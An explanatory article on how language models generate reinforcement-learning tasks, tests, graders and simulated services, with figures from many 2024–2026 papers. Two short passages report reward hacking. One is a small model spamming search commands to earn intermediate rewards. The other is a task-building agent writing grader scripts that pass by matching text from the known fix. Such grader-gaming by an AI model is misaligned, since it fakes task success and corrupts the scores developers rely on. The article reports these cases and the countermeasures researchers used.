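# AI systems that build reinforcement learning environments, tests and graders

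## What are training environments and graders, and why do AI developers need so many?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model on the results of its own behaviour. The model attempts a task, a program or a second model scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Supervised fine-tuning, which usually comes earlier, trains the model to imitate worked examples. Reinforcement learning does not need those examples, but it needs tasks, software in which the model can attempt them, and a reliable way to score the results.

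Developers of large language models use many training environments and graders, and at first people made most of them by hand. Between 2024 and 2026, developers began to give this work to language models, which now write instructions, tests, grading scripts and imitations of whole websites. The supply of environments and graders affects how quickly models gain new abilities, and developers could use the same methods to train models to behave safely.

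Definitions still vary, as Barber and Denain found when they interviewed 18 people at start-ups and AI laboratories for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. In the most common usage, an *environment* is the software setting in which the model acts, made up of files, tools, data and the rules for what each action changes. A *task* is one instruction to carry out in that setting, together with its *grader*, the program or model that turns the result into a score. Papers often call the grader a verifier. An *attempt*, or rollout, is one complete try at a task, and the *pass rate* is the share of a model's attempts that the grader accepts.

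### A bug as a training task

The Python algebra library SymPy has a function, `kernS`, that turns a typed formula into a symbolic expression. It once crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code used a variable before giving it a value. Someone reported the crash on GitHub, and a developer fixed it and added a test that checks whether the function returns the matching expression for that input. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents the case as a well-made item in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. SWE-bench is designed to measure models, but training tasks take the same form.

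The environment is a container, a sealed and disposable copy of an operating system, holding SymPy as it stood just before the repair. The instruction is the text of the bug report. The model's tool is a command line, which it can use to read files, run code and make edits. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical handbook on this kind of training, describes the same arrangement. The grader runs two sets of tests. One set failed before the developer's repair and passed after it. The other set passed both before and after, and must still pass, which catches a repair that breaks something else. The model sees neither set. The score is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The developer's repair serves as the *reference solution*, a known correct answer that shows the task is possible.

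Other tasks need more elaborate environments. Barber and Denain describe a copy of Airbnb in which the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, and a copy of Excel in which it must build a pivot table. One spreadsheet clone can host hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds only one, because preparing another repository takes little work. When no program can check the result, a second model often grades it against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria.

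### One training step

Many developers train with GRPO (group relative policy optimization). *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced the algorithm. In one training step on the SymPy bug, the training software might start eight fresh copies of the container and give the model the same bug report in each. The model chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ. In one, it might reproduce the crash and find the faulty line, while in another it might edit the wrong function. An attempt ends when the model submits its change or runs out of turns. The grader then runs the tests on all eight copies. Suppose two pass and six fail.

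GRPO converts each score into an *advantage*, a measure of how much better the attempt did than its siblings:

advantage = (score − group mean) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If two of eight attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The algorithm raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the passing attempts and lowers the probability of those in the failing attempts, in proportion to the advantage. A cap on the change in probability keeps a single update from moving the model too far. If only one attempt had passed, its advantage would have been about +2.65, because each success counts for more when successes are rare.

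Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *DRIFT* that GRPO gives all tokens of an attempt the same advantage, so a pointless directory listing in a successful attempt gets as much encouragement as the decisive edit. GRPO is attractive because it needs fewer computing resources than PPO, an older algorithm. PPO trains a second model, typically of comparable size, to predict what score to expect, while GRPO uses the group's average score.

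### When a group of attempts carries signal

However, if all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so practical versions of the formula add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The task then contributes nothing to the update, even though the developer has paid to run all eight attempts.

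How often this happens depends only on the pass rate *p* and the number of attempts *G*, provided the attempts are independent. The chance that all pass is p^G and the chance that all fail is (1 − p)^G. The chance that the group is mixed, and so carries a training signal, is therefore

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If a model solves a task 2% of the time, the chance that it fails eight times in a row is 0.98^8, or about 85%, which leaves about a 15% chance of a training signal. Making 64 attempts raises that chance to about 73% but takes eight times as much computing. A task with a 98% pass rate is just as unproductive, because the chance of eight successes in a row is also about 85%.

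| Pass rate | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% |
| 2% or 98% | 15% | 28% | 73% |
| 10% or 90% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 20% or 80% | 83% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The rules of thumb that Barber and Denain collected fit these figures at the low end. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A task with a pass rate of exactly zero may also be impossible. At the high end, one person suggested dropping a task at a pass rate of around 70%. The formula alone does not explain this, because at that rate 94% of groups of eight attempts still contain both successes and failures. The more likely reason is that the same computing power is more useful on other tasks. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) found that among tasks that produce a signal, some produce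 a much stronger one, and that these cluster at intermediate difficulty, where the model is uncertain.

Wasted groups are common. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups carried no signal at the worst point of training. Verma advises anyone running such training to track the share of groups with uniform scores. Coding is especially prone to the problem when the model is weak. In *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (2025), a model with 3 billion parameters attempted real GitHub issues and solved almost none. The researchers tried adding small rewards for intermediate steps, such as a correctly formed tool call. When they summed the rewards, the share of attempts in which the model submitted anything fell from 47.6% to 1.4% within 100 training steps, as the model began repeating search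 commands that earned the small rewards. This is *reward hacking*, getting a high score through a flaw in the grader or environment without doing the task as intended. Withholding the small rewards until the model had changed some code prevented the collapse.

Groups in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails are useless for training only because GRPO compares each attempt with the group's average. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) uses a fixed reference instead, scoring every pass as +1 and every failure as −1, so a group of eight failures still pushes the model away from those attempts. The paper proves that this push locally raises the chance of at least one success in the group, but the proof assumes a pass rate above zero. A task the model cannot solve at all needs another remedy, usually starting with an easier task.

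### Why tasks wear out

A task's pass rate depends on the model attempting it, so the rate changes as the model trains. A model may repair a bug 2% of the time at first and half the time some weeks later, when nearly every group of attempts is informative. Later still, it may repair the bug almost every time, and the task is then no longer useful for training it.

*Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly training problems stop being useful as a model improves. A small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, was trained on 12,000 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. At the start, there were almost no problems that the model solved on all eight attempts. Within 50 training steps, it solved more than half of them every time. That share later levelled off at about 75%, which left roughly 3,000 useful problems. Only about 5% remained entirely unsolved at step 250.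 The mathematics problems suited the model well from the start, and a set of difficult coding tasks would presumably stay useful for longer, but the trend would be the same.

A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University saw the same rise in fully solved problems while developing *DAPO* (2025), a modified form of GRPO. They drew more problems than they needed, discarded those whose attempts all received the same score, and kept drawing until the batch was full. Adding this step to their other changes raised the model's score on a mathematics competition, AIME 2024, from 42 to 50 points, the largest gain from any single change they listed. Filtering keeps the batch informative, but it uses up problems faster. Each batch held 512 problems with 16 attempts at each, and the whole collection had about 17,000 problems, so a run goes through all of them in about 33 batches, or fewer once the discarded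 problems are counted.

Developers also can't sort tasks just once, before training, because a task's usefulness can change during training. In *Train at Moving Edge*, a large fraction of problems moved between high, low and zero usefulness from step 500 to step 1,000, so earlier pass rates were a poor guide to which problems would be useful next.

Some tasks that a model already solves on every attempt can be reused for training. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) describes a method that adds constructed wrong attempts to groups of all-correct ones, so that each group again contains both good and bad attempts to learn from. Over 80 training steps, the number of solved problems grew by 443, and accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 22% to 33%. The paper calls the experiment preliminary and suggests that such recycling reduces the need for new, harder problems. That seems right up to a point, because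 recycling can make a model more reliable at what it already does, but it probably wouldn't teach a skill that the old tasks never required.

So developers keep looking for harder tasks and different kinds of tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but transfer less well to other abilities. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trained its Composer 2.5 model on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as the previous version, mainly to obtain more difficult ones. Cursor's *Composer 2 technical report*, which covers that previous version, describes a system for running hundreds of thousands of sealed coding environments.

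### From checked answers to machine-built settings

In early 2024 the tasks were mostly questions with answers. *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 mathematics questions, and a trained model scored the answers. OpenAI began the present wave of reinforcement learning that September with o1, which it trained on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program could check. By March 2025, *DAPO* had reduced grading to a rule that compared the final answer with the correct one. In a small early case of a model reshaping tasks to suit a grader, *DAPO* used a language model to rewrite questions so that every answer was a whole number, which made the comparison easy.

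During 2025, developers shifted their emphasis to models that use tools. Together AI trained a coding agent, DeepSWE, using only reinforcement learning, and rewarded it only when it submitted a change that passed all the tests. In 200 training steps, its score rose from 23% to 42% on SWE-bench Verified, the subset of SWE-bench that OpenAI had screened for faulty items. Developers next turned to simulated office software, for tasks such as filing expense reports or updating customer records. Barber and Denain's interviewees expected much of the coming growth to be in this area.

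By 2025, models were also writing parts of the tasks. *R2E-Gym* (2025) assembled more than 8,100 coding tasks by generating tests and deriving problem descriptions from recorded code changes, which made it less reliant on bug reports and tests written by people. The survey *Scaling Environments for LLM Agents* (2025) treats the environment as an active producer of training data. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) traces a progression in the research from environments built around a given task, to those derived from real-world material, to those a model invents from scratch.

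### The parts a model can build

People did all the work behind the SymPy task, most of it for reasons other than creating a task. A model can now do any part of that work. It can prepare the setting, which for a repository means installing the right versions of all the software the tests need to run. OpenAI found this setup unreliable enough in SWE-bench that correct repairs sometimes failed. A model can also write the instruction, as in *R2E-Gym*, and the grader, whether that is a set of tests or a rubric. If no developer has ever solved the task, a model can produce the reference solution too.

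The remaining part is quality control, some of which can be automated. A script can confirm that the tests fail on the broken code and pass on the reference solution, but it takes judgement to decide whether the tests demand something the instruction never mentions. OpenAI employed 93 software developers to check 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for such problems, with three people on each task, and discarded 68.3% of the tasks under a deliberately strict standard. Li and colleagues find that methods for checking correctness are now well established, but that researchers have done much less work on measuring whether a collection of environments is varied, difficult and realistic enough to be worth training on.

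## How does a model turn existing software into coding tasks with tests?

Coding tasks for training usually start from public repositories on GitHub, a code-hosting site. A repository holds a project's code, its tests and a record of every change, so it already contains much of what a task needs. Each recorded change is a *commit*. A *pull request* is a group of proposed changes that other developers review before merging them into the project.

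Turning a repository into tasks takes four steps. A person or model installs the project in a container so that its tests run, finds or creates a fault in the code, writes a problem statement, and runs the tests with and without the fault to decide whether to keep the task. In 2024 people did most of the installation by hand. By early 2026 models did nearly all the work, and a single collection could hold about 800,000 tasks, up from about 2,400.

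### From a function to a task

An invented example shows what happens after installation. A small library has a function that splits a list into pages:

```python
def paginate(items, per_page):
    pages = []
    for start in range(0, len(items), per_page):
        pages.append(items[start:start + per_page])
    return pages
```

The library already has three tests for it:

```python
def test_even():
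    assert paginate([1, 2, 3, 4], 2) == [[1, 2], [3, 4]]

def test_empty():
    assert paginate([], 2) == []

def test_remainder():
    assert paginate([1, 2, 3, 4, 5], 2) == [[1, 2], [3, 4], [5]]
```

A model told to introduce a subtle bug changes `len(items)` to `len(items) - 1`. The loop now stops one position early, which matters only when the last page should hold a single item. The first two tests still pass, but `test_remainder` fails because the function returns `[[1, 2], [3, 4]]` and omits the 5.

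The model then receives the code change, the failing test and the test's output, and writes a report in the style of a user:

> **Last search result goes missing**
>
> I show results two to a page. With five results, `paginate(["a", "b", "c", "d", "e"], 2)` gives me two pages, and "e" isn't on either. I expected a third page with just "e". With four results everything looks fine.

The report describes the symptom without mentioning the loop. The model in training gets this report and the damaged library, and scores 1 if its repair passes all three tests. The original function is the reference solution, but other repairs would also pass, such as adding the leftover item after the loop.

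If the library had lacked `test_remainder`, all its tests would have passed and the builder would have discarded the bug, even though the code was still broken.

### The fail-before, pass-after check

Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, give an exact version of the check for tasks based on real fixes. They run the tests that came with a pull request on the code before and after the fix, and keep the task if it meets three conditions:

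1. At least one test fails before the fix.
2. Every test that failed before the fix passes after it.
3. Every test that passed before the fix still passes after it.

At least one of the chosen tests must fail before the fix, and all of them must pass after it. To plant a bug, the builder starts with working code and keeps the bug if it makes at least one passing test fail.

The check doesn't show whether the problem statement describes what the tests require, and it is valid only if the tests ran. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes one developer's own system for building environments, warns that relying only on a command's exit code or surface-level logs can let through environments that never run the intended tests.

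### Real past fixes

The most direct source of faults is a project's own history. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) extracted 64,689 candidate tasks from 358 Python repositories. Each candidate paired a reported issue with the code change that resolved it, but none had a working environment. Python has no universal way to install a project, and old code often fails with newer versions of the packages it depends on. The team therefore chose 11 repositories with many candidates and configured them largely by hand, using the installation files from the time of each issue. This took about 200 hours of human work and 10,000 hours of processor time, and produced 2,438 tasks that passed the check, or about five minutes of human work per task.

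Badertdinov and colleagues, at the cloud company Nebius, automated the installation. They started with about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 Python repositories and kept the roughly 153,400 that resolved a single issue, changed between 1 and 15 files, and added or modified a test. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then picked the files in each project that were likely to explain how to install it and condensed them into a structured recipe, which a script carried out. If the installation or the tests crashed, the model read the error log and revised the recipe.

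The team grouped fixes by project version so that all fixes to version 1.2 of a library, for example, could share one environment. The method found a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of repositories. The final SWE-rebench collection had 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories. The team also tried an agent, a model that runs commands and chooses its next step from the output. The agent sometimes configured environments more effectively but used much more computing power, so they kept the scripted method.

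### Faults that a model inserts

Both collections depend on developers having fixed a bug, described it and tested the repair. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) avoided this dependence by first building one environment for a project's current version and then breaking the code in hundreds of different ways. To set up the environment, an agent had up to 100 steps to install the project and run its tests. A person checked the result, and the team kept repositories in which more than 80% of the existing tests passed.

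The team created bugs by five methods and compared four of them. For each of the four, they had a stronger model attempt 1,000 tasks, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on some of the successful attempts, and tested the smaller model on SWE-bench Verified. They used the same number of successful attempts for each method.

| How the bug was made | Candidates that broke a test | Cost per candidate | Score after training |
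|---|---|---|---|
| A model adds a bug to a working function | 56.0% | 0.38¢ | 5.7% |
| A model rewrites a function from its header and description | 35.0% | 3.93¢ | 8.8% |
| A program edits the code by rule, e.g. deletes a loop | 40.2% | none | 8.6% |
| A model undoes a past pull request | 33.8% | 5.53¢ | 9.2% |
| A program combines bugs already found | 96.9% | none | not compared |

Many candidate bugs fail to break a test, so a usable bug costs more than a candidate. Dividing the cost per candidate by the success rate gives about 0.7 cents for a bug added on request, 11 cents for a rewritten function and 16 cents for an undone pull request. Bugs added on request were the cheapest of these but the least useful for training. Simple rules, which need no model, produced bugs about as useful as those recovered from real pull requests. The scores for rules, rewritten functions and pull requests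 are too close to rank, since each has a margin of error of nearly two points.

SWE-smith contains 50,137 tasks from 128 repositories and cost $1,360, or about 2.7 cents per task. That sum paid for problem statements for only about 10,000 bugs. Each statement cost roughly 2.5 cents, so a task that includes one would cost about 5 cents. The human work took about 20 hours in total. For each repository, someone spent around seven minutes extracting the correct installation steps from the agent's log and another minute writing code to read the test results. All of a repository's tasks share one environment, which reduced storage to 295 gigabytes. Yang and colleagues estimate that a separate environment for every task would have needed 50 to 150 terabytes.

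The main objection to planted bugs is that they may not resemble the mistakes programmers make. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a model to classify bugs and found that SWE-smith's were heavily skewed towards logic errors, such as a wrong condition. Few were the mismatched interfaces and inconsistent internal states that are common in large projects. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) addresses this by training a model to insert bugs, using the repaired code from real fixes as input and the faulty code as output. Evaluators judged the bugs from its two versions more likely to occur in real development in 55.9% and 61.2% of cases, a modest advantage. In self-play systems, the model in training plants the bugs itself.

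### Commits without bug reports

*R2E-Gym* builds coding tasks from commits, including the many useful changes that developers make without filing an issue or writing a test. It uses rules and a language model to select interesting commits. If a commit has suitable tests, *R2E-Gym* uses them, and otherwise a model generates them.

A model also had to write the problem statement from the finished fix. When it saw only the code change, it often wrote a generic description that missed the actual problem. Because people's bug reports often include failing tests and error output, the researchers gave the model the same evidence, which made its descriptions more precise. This approach yielded more than 2.5 times as many tasks as relying on GitHub issues.

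The generated descriptions also worked about as well as real issue texts for training. A model trained on 400 successful attempts at tasks with real issue texts solved 28.0% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 27.8% for one trained with generated texts. Yang and colleagues trained a smaller model, which scored 7.8% with original texts, 7.7% with generated ones and 6.4% with a fixed template. Writing task descriptions therefore seems to be one of the easier parts to automate. Installation was harder, and the *R2E-Gym* team still searched semi-manually for package versions that worked together.

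### Dividing the work among agents

The systems of 2026 use agents to install the software, since an agent can try a command, read the error and try something else. *SWE-Factory* (2025) had already split the work among four agents. One explored the repository, one wrote the installation script, one wrote the test script, and one diagnosed failures and returned the work to the agent that had made the mistake.

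Zhao and colleagues at Renmin University of China and ByteDance built Scale-SWE, a system that uses three agents. The team started with about 23,000 Python repositories and 6 million pull requests. A language model screened out trivial changes and unsuitable projects, leaving about 1 million pull requests for the agents.

The *environment builder* starts in a container with a copy of the repository. It reads the installation files, installs packages and runs the tests until they pass. It is instructed not to change any project file, so it can't get the tests to pass by altering the software. A model then turns its successful commands into a script that rebuilds the container. The environment builder does this for at most ten pull requests per repository. For each remaining pull request, the system tries the environment built for the nearest one in the project's history and drops the pull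 request if the tests fail there.

The *test writer* reads the code change and writes between two and ten tests, depending on the size of the change. It runs them on the code before and after the change and revises them until they fail on the old version and pass on the new one. Its instructions are to test the project's public functions and never call a newly added function directly. A test that did so would crash on the old code only because the function did not exist yet, and would reject a correct repair that gave the function another name.

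The *problem writer* sees both the code change and the tests. The original developers' tests sometimes call functions that the code change adds, and the problem statement must then name those functions or nobody could solve the task. Otherwise the agent must describe the bug as a user would, without revealing the fix. If the pull request has no useful description, the agent is instructed to make up a likely error message from the code change, which seems an obvious source of mistakes. Zhao and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Pro for this job because it gave away less of the solution, and DeepSeek models for the other two jobs. Finally, a script deletes later project history from the container so the model in training can't look up the answer.

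The result was 100,000 tasks from 5,200 repositories. Four doctoral students checked 100 of them and judged 94 valid.

*SWE-Hub* (2026), from the Chinese company Baidu, divides the work further. Its Env Agent stops once the tests can run and produce readable results, even if some of them fail. This separates two problems that look alike from outside, because a missing system library and a genuine bug can both end in a failed test run. A Test Agent finds the right test command and, where necessary, writes an adapter that converts the output to a standard format. Several task generators then share the finished environment:

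- **SWE-Scale** plants small bugs in the manner of SWE-smith. It uses a parser that handles many programming languages, so adding a language mostly means writing a configuration file.
- **Bug Agent** makes a plausible-looking improvement that breaks an assumption elsewhere in the project, so that the failure appears far from its cause. An Issue Agent writes the report, and a filter rejects any report that gives away the cause.
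- **SWE-Architect** empties the bodies of a group of related functions and writes a requirements document for them. The model in training must write the missing code, and the original code serves as the reference solution.

Baidu describes the design in detail but gives no task counts, survival rates, costs or training results, so it's hard to tell how well the system works.

In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba's Qwen laboratory and Zhejiang University had a single agent handle both the environment and the tests. They required each task to have one script that reports failure on the faulty code and success on the fixed code, whatever the programming language. The agent can switch the repository between the two versions to test its script. Letting it retry after a failed check raised the share of successful builds from 82.6% to 94% on held-out pull requests.

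Some of the agent's scripts passed the check without running the software, by searching the source files for text from the known fix. This is reward hacking by the model that builds the task, and such a grader would reject a correct fix that was worded differently. Chen and colleagues added a second check, in which a model inspects each script and rejects those that only match text. On 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 85.0% if text-matching scripts counted and 77.8% if they did not. The team trained a smaller model that reached 78.4% and used it to build 807,693 tasks.

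### How many candidates survive, and how much models gain

| System | Repositories | Tasks | Candidates kept | SWE-bench Verified, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 11 | 2,438 | 3.8% | 7.0% → 20.6% |
| R2E-Gym (training subset) | 10 | 4,578 | – | 7.0% → 34.4% |
| SWE-smith | 128 | 50,137 | 50% | 6.8% → 40.2% |
| SWE-rebench | 3,468 | 21,336 | 14% | 11.3% → 39.0% |
| Scale-SWE | 5,200 | 100,000 | 10% | 22.0% → 64.0% |
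| SWE-Universe | 52,960 | 807,693 | 76% | 50.3% → over 61% |

The share of candidates kept depends heavily on the stage at which counting starts. SWE-Gym's share is low mainly because the team prepared only 11 of its 358 repositories. SWE-Universe's 76% applies to pull requests that had already passed strict filters, including one that required tests. SWE-Universe kept about 2.4% of all the pull requests it collected, and Scale-SWE kept about 1.7%. Building a large collection of tasks therefore still requires an enormous number of past code changes, unless the builders insert bugs themselves.

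The gains in the last column aren't directly comparable either. For SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym, SWE-smith and Scale-SWE, the researchers had stronger teacher models attempt the tasks, used the tests to select successful attempts, and trained a smaller model to imitate them. The score therefore depends on the teacher and the starting model as well as on the tasks. With SWE-smith, for example, Yang and colleagues reached 40.2%, while Zhao and colleagues reached 54.6% using a newer starting model and a different teacher. For SWE-rebench, the testing conditions may differ between the two figures, because Badertdinov and colleagues tested the untrained model and the trained model's score is from a paper by Zhao and colleagues.

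Zhao and colleagues made one closer comparison, using the same starting model and training method for three collections. Training on Scale-SWE gave a score of 64.0%, compared with 54.8% for SWE-Gym and 54.6% for SWE-smith. They conclude that real faults are inherently more effective for training than planted ones. SWE-Gym's result gives this some support, because its real faults roughly matched SWE-smith's planted ones with only a twentieth as many tasks. But Scale-SWE's lead could also come from its much wider range of projects, since it beat SWE-Gym, which also uses real faults, by almost as much as it beat SWE-smith.

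There is less evidence from reinforcement learning itself. Chen and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model with the pass-or-fail result of their scripts as the only score. Its success rate rose from about 32% to 42% on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in languages other than Python. This shows that automatically built graders can provide a useful training signal.

### Software that resists the method

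How often a model succeeds in setting up a project varies widely by programming language. The model that Chen and colleagues trained for this task succeeded on 85% of pull requests in Python, 83% in Rust, 70% in C# and 57.5% in C and C++. Rust's rate is probably high because nearly all Rust projects use the same tool to build and test their code. C and C++ projects often have their own build scripts and print test results in their own formats. Automatic setup has still expanded to more languages, and the second version of SWE-rebench covers 20, according to *SWE-MILE* (2026).

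Installation was still an unsolved problem in November 2026. *EnvAgent* (2026) tested automatic set-up on 54 open-source repositories and research projects. Its specialised group of agents produced a working environment for an average of 43.5 of them, compared with 23.5 for the general coding tools Codex and Claude Code. The gap suggests that success depends on a good procedure as well as a capable model.

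Before the installation stage, Scale-SWE excludes projects that train neural networks, need graphics processors, or mainly pass requests to an outside service. Its collection therefore offers little practice in machine-learning engineering, a skill AI developers would presumably value. SWE-smith discards any bug that makes the test suite run for more than two minutes, which makes it harder to create tasks from software with slow tests.

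The hardest limit to remove is the quality of the existing tests. A planted bug is kept only if some test detects it, so the builder loses the faults that the original developers never thought to test for. *SWE-Hub* points out that the most severe and subtle faults may be the hardest to confirm this way. It proposes having a model write a new test whenever a plausible bug breaks none of the old ones. Scale-SWE's test writer already does something similar for real fixes, but there the developer's repair shows the correct behaviour. *SWE-Hub* also leaves faults in performance, security and concurrency (several processes running at once) to future work.

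## How does a model build a whole simulated workplace or website?

Coding tasks start from existing software, but office and consumer software is harder to reuse, so developers have a model write a small imitation of the service. The code behind an airline's booking system or a company's payroll is private, and many services have no public interface that a program can use. Training on the real service would also mean sending it thousands of requests and then undoing every change.

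Most of these imitations consist of a database, which holds the state of the simulated world, and a set of *tools*, which are functions the model in training can call to read or change the database. They have no pages or buttons. After an attempt, the grader usually checks what changed in the database.

### From a site name to a working service

*Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent World Model, a system that writes such services from scratch. The team, from the University of North Carolina and the data company Snowflake, used GPT-5 for every stage.

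They began with the names of 100 popular websites and had GPT-5 propose similar ones until they had 1,000. A filter kept only services whose users create, read, update and delete records. This rule excluded news sites and search engines, because a model can invent a plausible order history but not a useful encyclopedia. The team also removed near-duplicates and limited the number of sites in common categories such as online shopping.

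GPT-5 then wrote ten user requests for each service, before any of the software existed. One request for a music-streaming service is to create a playlist called "Morning Focus 2025" and add the ten most popular tracks by Daft Punk. The requests serve as a specification. This one implies tables for artists, tracks and playlists, and a popularity figure for every track.

Next, GPT-5 designed a database with only the tables that the ten requests needed and filled it with invented records. It had to work out which records each request requires. For example, the playlist request is impossible unless the database holds at least ten Daft Punk tracks.

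Once the data existed, GPT-5 listed each tool's name, inputs and output, and then wrote the program. It made the list first because asking directly for the code of 30 or more tools often produced tools that didn't fit together. The program that imitates Spotify has about 2,400 lines. One of its tools adds a row to the playlist table, and another lists the current user's playlists. All the tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software.

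Finally, GPT-5 wrote a checking function for each request. The function compares the database before and after a model attempts the request and reports the relevant differences, such as whether a playlist with the right name now exists and which tracks are on it. GPT-5 then reads this report and a transcript of the attempt and decides whether the model completed the task.

If generated code crashed, GPT-5 received the error message and tried again, up to five times. This doesn't catch code that runs but does the wrong thing.

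The result was 1,000 environments and 10,000 tasks, at a cost of roughly $57 per 100 environments. The average environment has 35 tools, about 2,000 lines of code and 18.5 tables. It has only 129 records, or about seven per table, far fewer than a real business would have.

### What training on Agent World Model achieved

Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train open Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Limited computing power restricted them to 526 environments and 3,315 tasks. Each training step used 16 attempts at each of 64 tasks, so 1,024 separate environment copies ran at once. A completed task scored 1, a partly completed one 0.1 and a failed one 0. A badly formed tool call ended the attempt with a score of −1.

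The team tested the models on three held-out benchmarks. BFCLv3, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, tests whether a model calls the right function with the right inputs. τ²-bench consists of customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, and MCP-Universe uses real online services. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 53.8 to 65.9 on BFCLv3, from 26.4 to 33.5 on τ²-bench and from 6.7 to 11.2 on MCP-Universe.

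The gains on BFCLv3 were mostly on easy items. The score rose by 26.7 points on tasks that need few tool calls but only 1.1 points on those that need many, a disappointing result for environments designed to teach long tasks. The test format may also have helped the trained models. Wang and colleagues adapted the benchmarks to use two commands, one to list the available tools and one to call a tool by name, which these models had practised throughout training and the untrained models had not.

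The improvement also depended on how much history the model saw and how its attempts were graded. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 64.5 on BFCLv3 after training in which it saw only the last few turns of each attempt, as many deployed agents do. A version that trained and ran with the full history scored 55.4, barely above the untrained model's 54.9. Grading mattered about as much, with the same model scoring 51.9 when the judge read only the transcript and 55.7 when the checking functions decided alone.

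The 8-billion-parameter model got worse in one area, dropping from 76.4 to 70.8 on BFCLv3's hallucination items, which include cases where the model should not call a tool. Wang and colleagues suspect the format rule caused the drop because it always encouraged tool use.

### Testing the tools before writing the tasks

*EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tests an environment's behaviour more thoroughly before using it. To choose which services to simulate, the team at Renmin University of China started from two existing collections of tool-use tasks. A model picked out the tasks that depend on a service whose data changes, and described that service. For instance, a request to move a flight implies a booking system. The model then planned the service's data, rules and tools, and wrote each tool as a function in a single Python program.

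Two more models tested the program. One, the tester, was given the tool descriptions and the current data but not the code. It made 100 calls, some deliberately wrong, such as deleting a file that didn't exist. The other, the checker, read the code and judged whether each result and each change in the data was correct. The team discarded any environment in which fewer than 85% of the calls passed. This left 191 environments with an average of 18.6 tools. Each cost about a dollar to build, and testing accounted for three-quarters of that.

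Once an environment passed, a model filled it with data and then wrote a task, which makes the task less likely to refer to an order or customer that doesn't exist. The model broke the task into a checklist and wrote a small function for each item. Each function checks the final state of the environment and returns true or false, and the score is the share that return true. For example, if a task has one check each for cancelling an order, refunding the customer and restocking the item, an attempt that skips only the restocking scores two-thirds.

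Any sequence of tool calls that reaches the right final state earns full marks. Older graders compared the model's calls with a reference sequence and so rejected valid alternatives. Partial credit also separates nearly correct attempts from those that achieved nothing. But every check counts equally, so an attempt can score well while missing what matters most to the user.

Song and colleagues produced about 7,000 of these scenarios at six cents each. In some attempts the model receives the whole task at the start, while in others a second model plays a customer who reveals the details in conversation.

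The team first had a larger Qwen3 model work in 140 of the environments and trained smaller models to imitate about 9,000 of its attempts. They then used the other 51 environments for reinforcement learning. The table gives each score before training, after imitation and after reinforcement learning. τ-bench is the predecessor of τ²-bench, and ACEBench-Agent is another test of tool use over many steps.

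| Model size | BFCLv3, multi-turn part | τ-bench | ACEBench-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 9.8 → 18.1 → 23.0 | 12.5 → 17.4 → 16.3 | 32.0 → 43.6 → 50.0 |
| 4 billion | 25.4 → 34.9 → 38.0 | 33.4 → 38.2 → 41.1 | 55.3 → 66.7 → 70.6 |
| 8 billion | 28.9 → 37.0 → 41.9 | 38.2 → 41.4 → 44.8 | 60.0 → 71.7 → 72.5 |

Imitation produced most of the improvement, and reinforcement learning added more in every case except the smallest model on τ-bench. The 8-billion-parameter model also improved without the imitation stage, reaching 37.6 on the multi-turn part of BFCLv3.

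Wang and colleagues ran the released EnvScaler models through their own tests. On the multi-turn part of BFCLv3, they measured the untrained 8-billion-parameter model at 43.9, while Song and colleagues had measured it at 28.9. After training on either EnvScaler or Agent World Model, it scored 45.0. So the size of the gain depends heavily on how researchers run the test.

EnvScaler outscored Agent World Model on τ²-bench at that size, 39.4 to 33.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that EnvScaler's source tasks may overlap with the benchmark. Another likely reason is that EnvScaler, unlike Agent World Model, includes practice with simulated customers.

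### Working out the answer before the question

A model that writes a task in one go may produce one with no solution, or with more than one, and the builder must then work out which answer to accept. Several systems avoid this by constructing a solution before writing the task.

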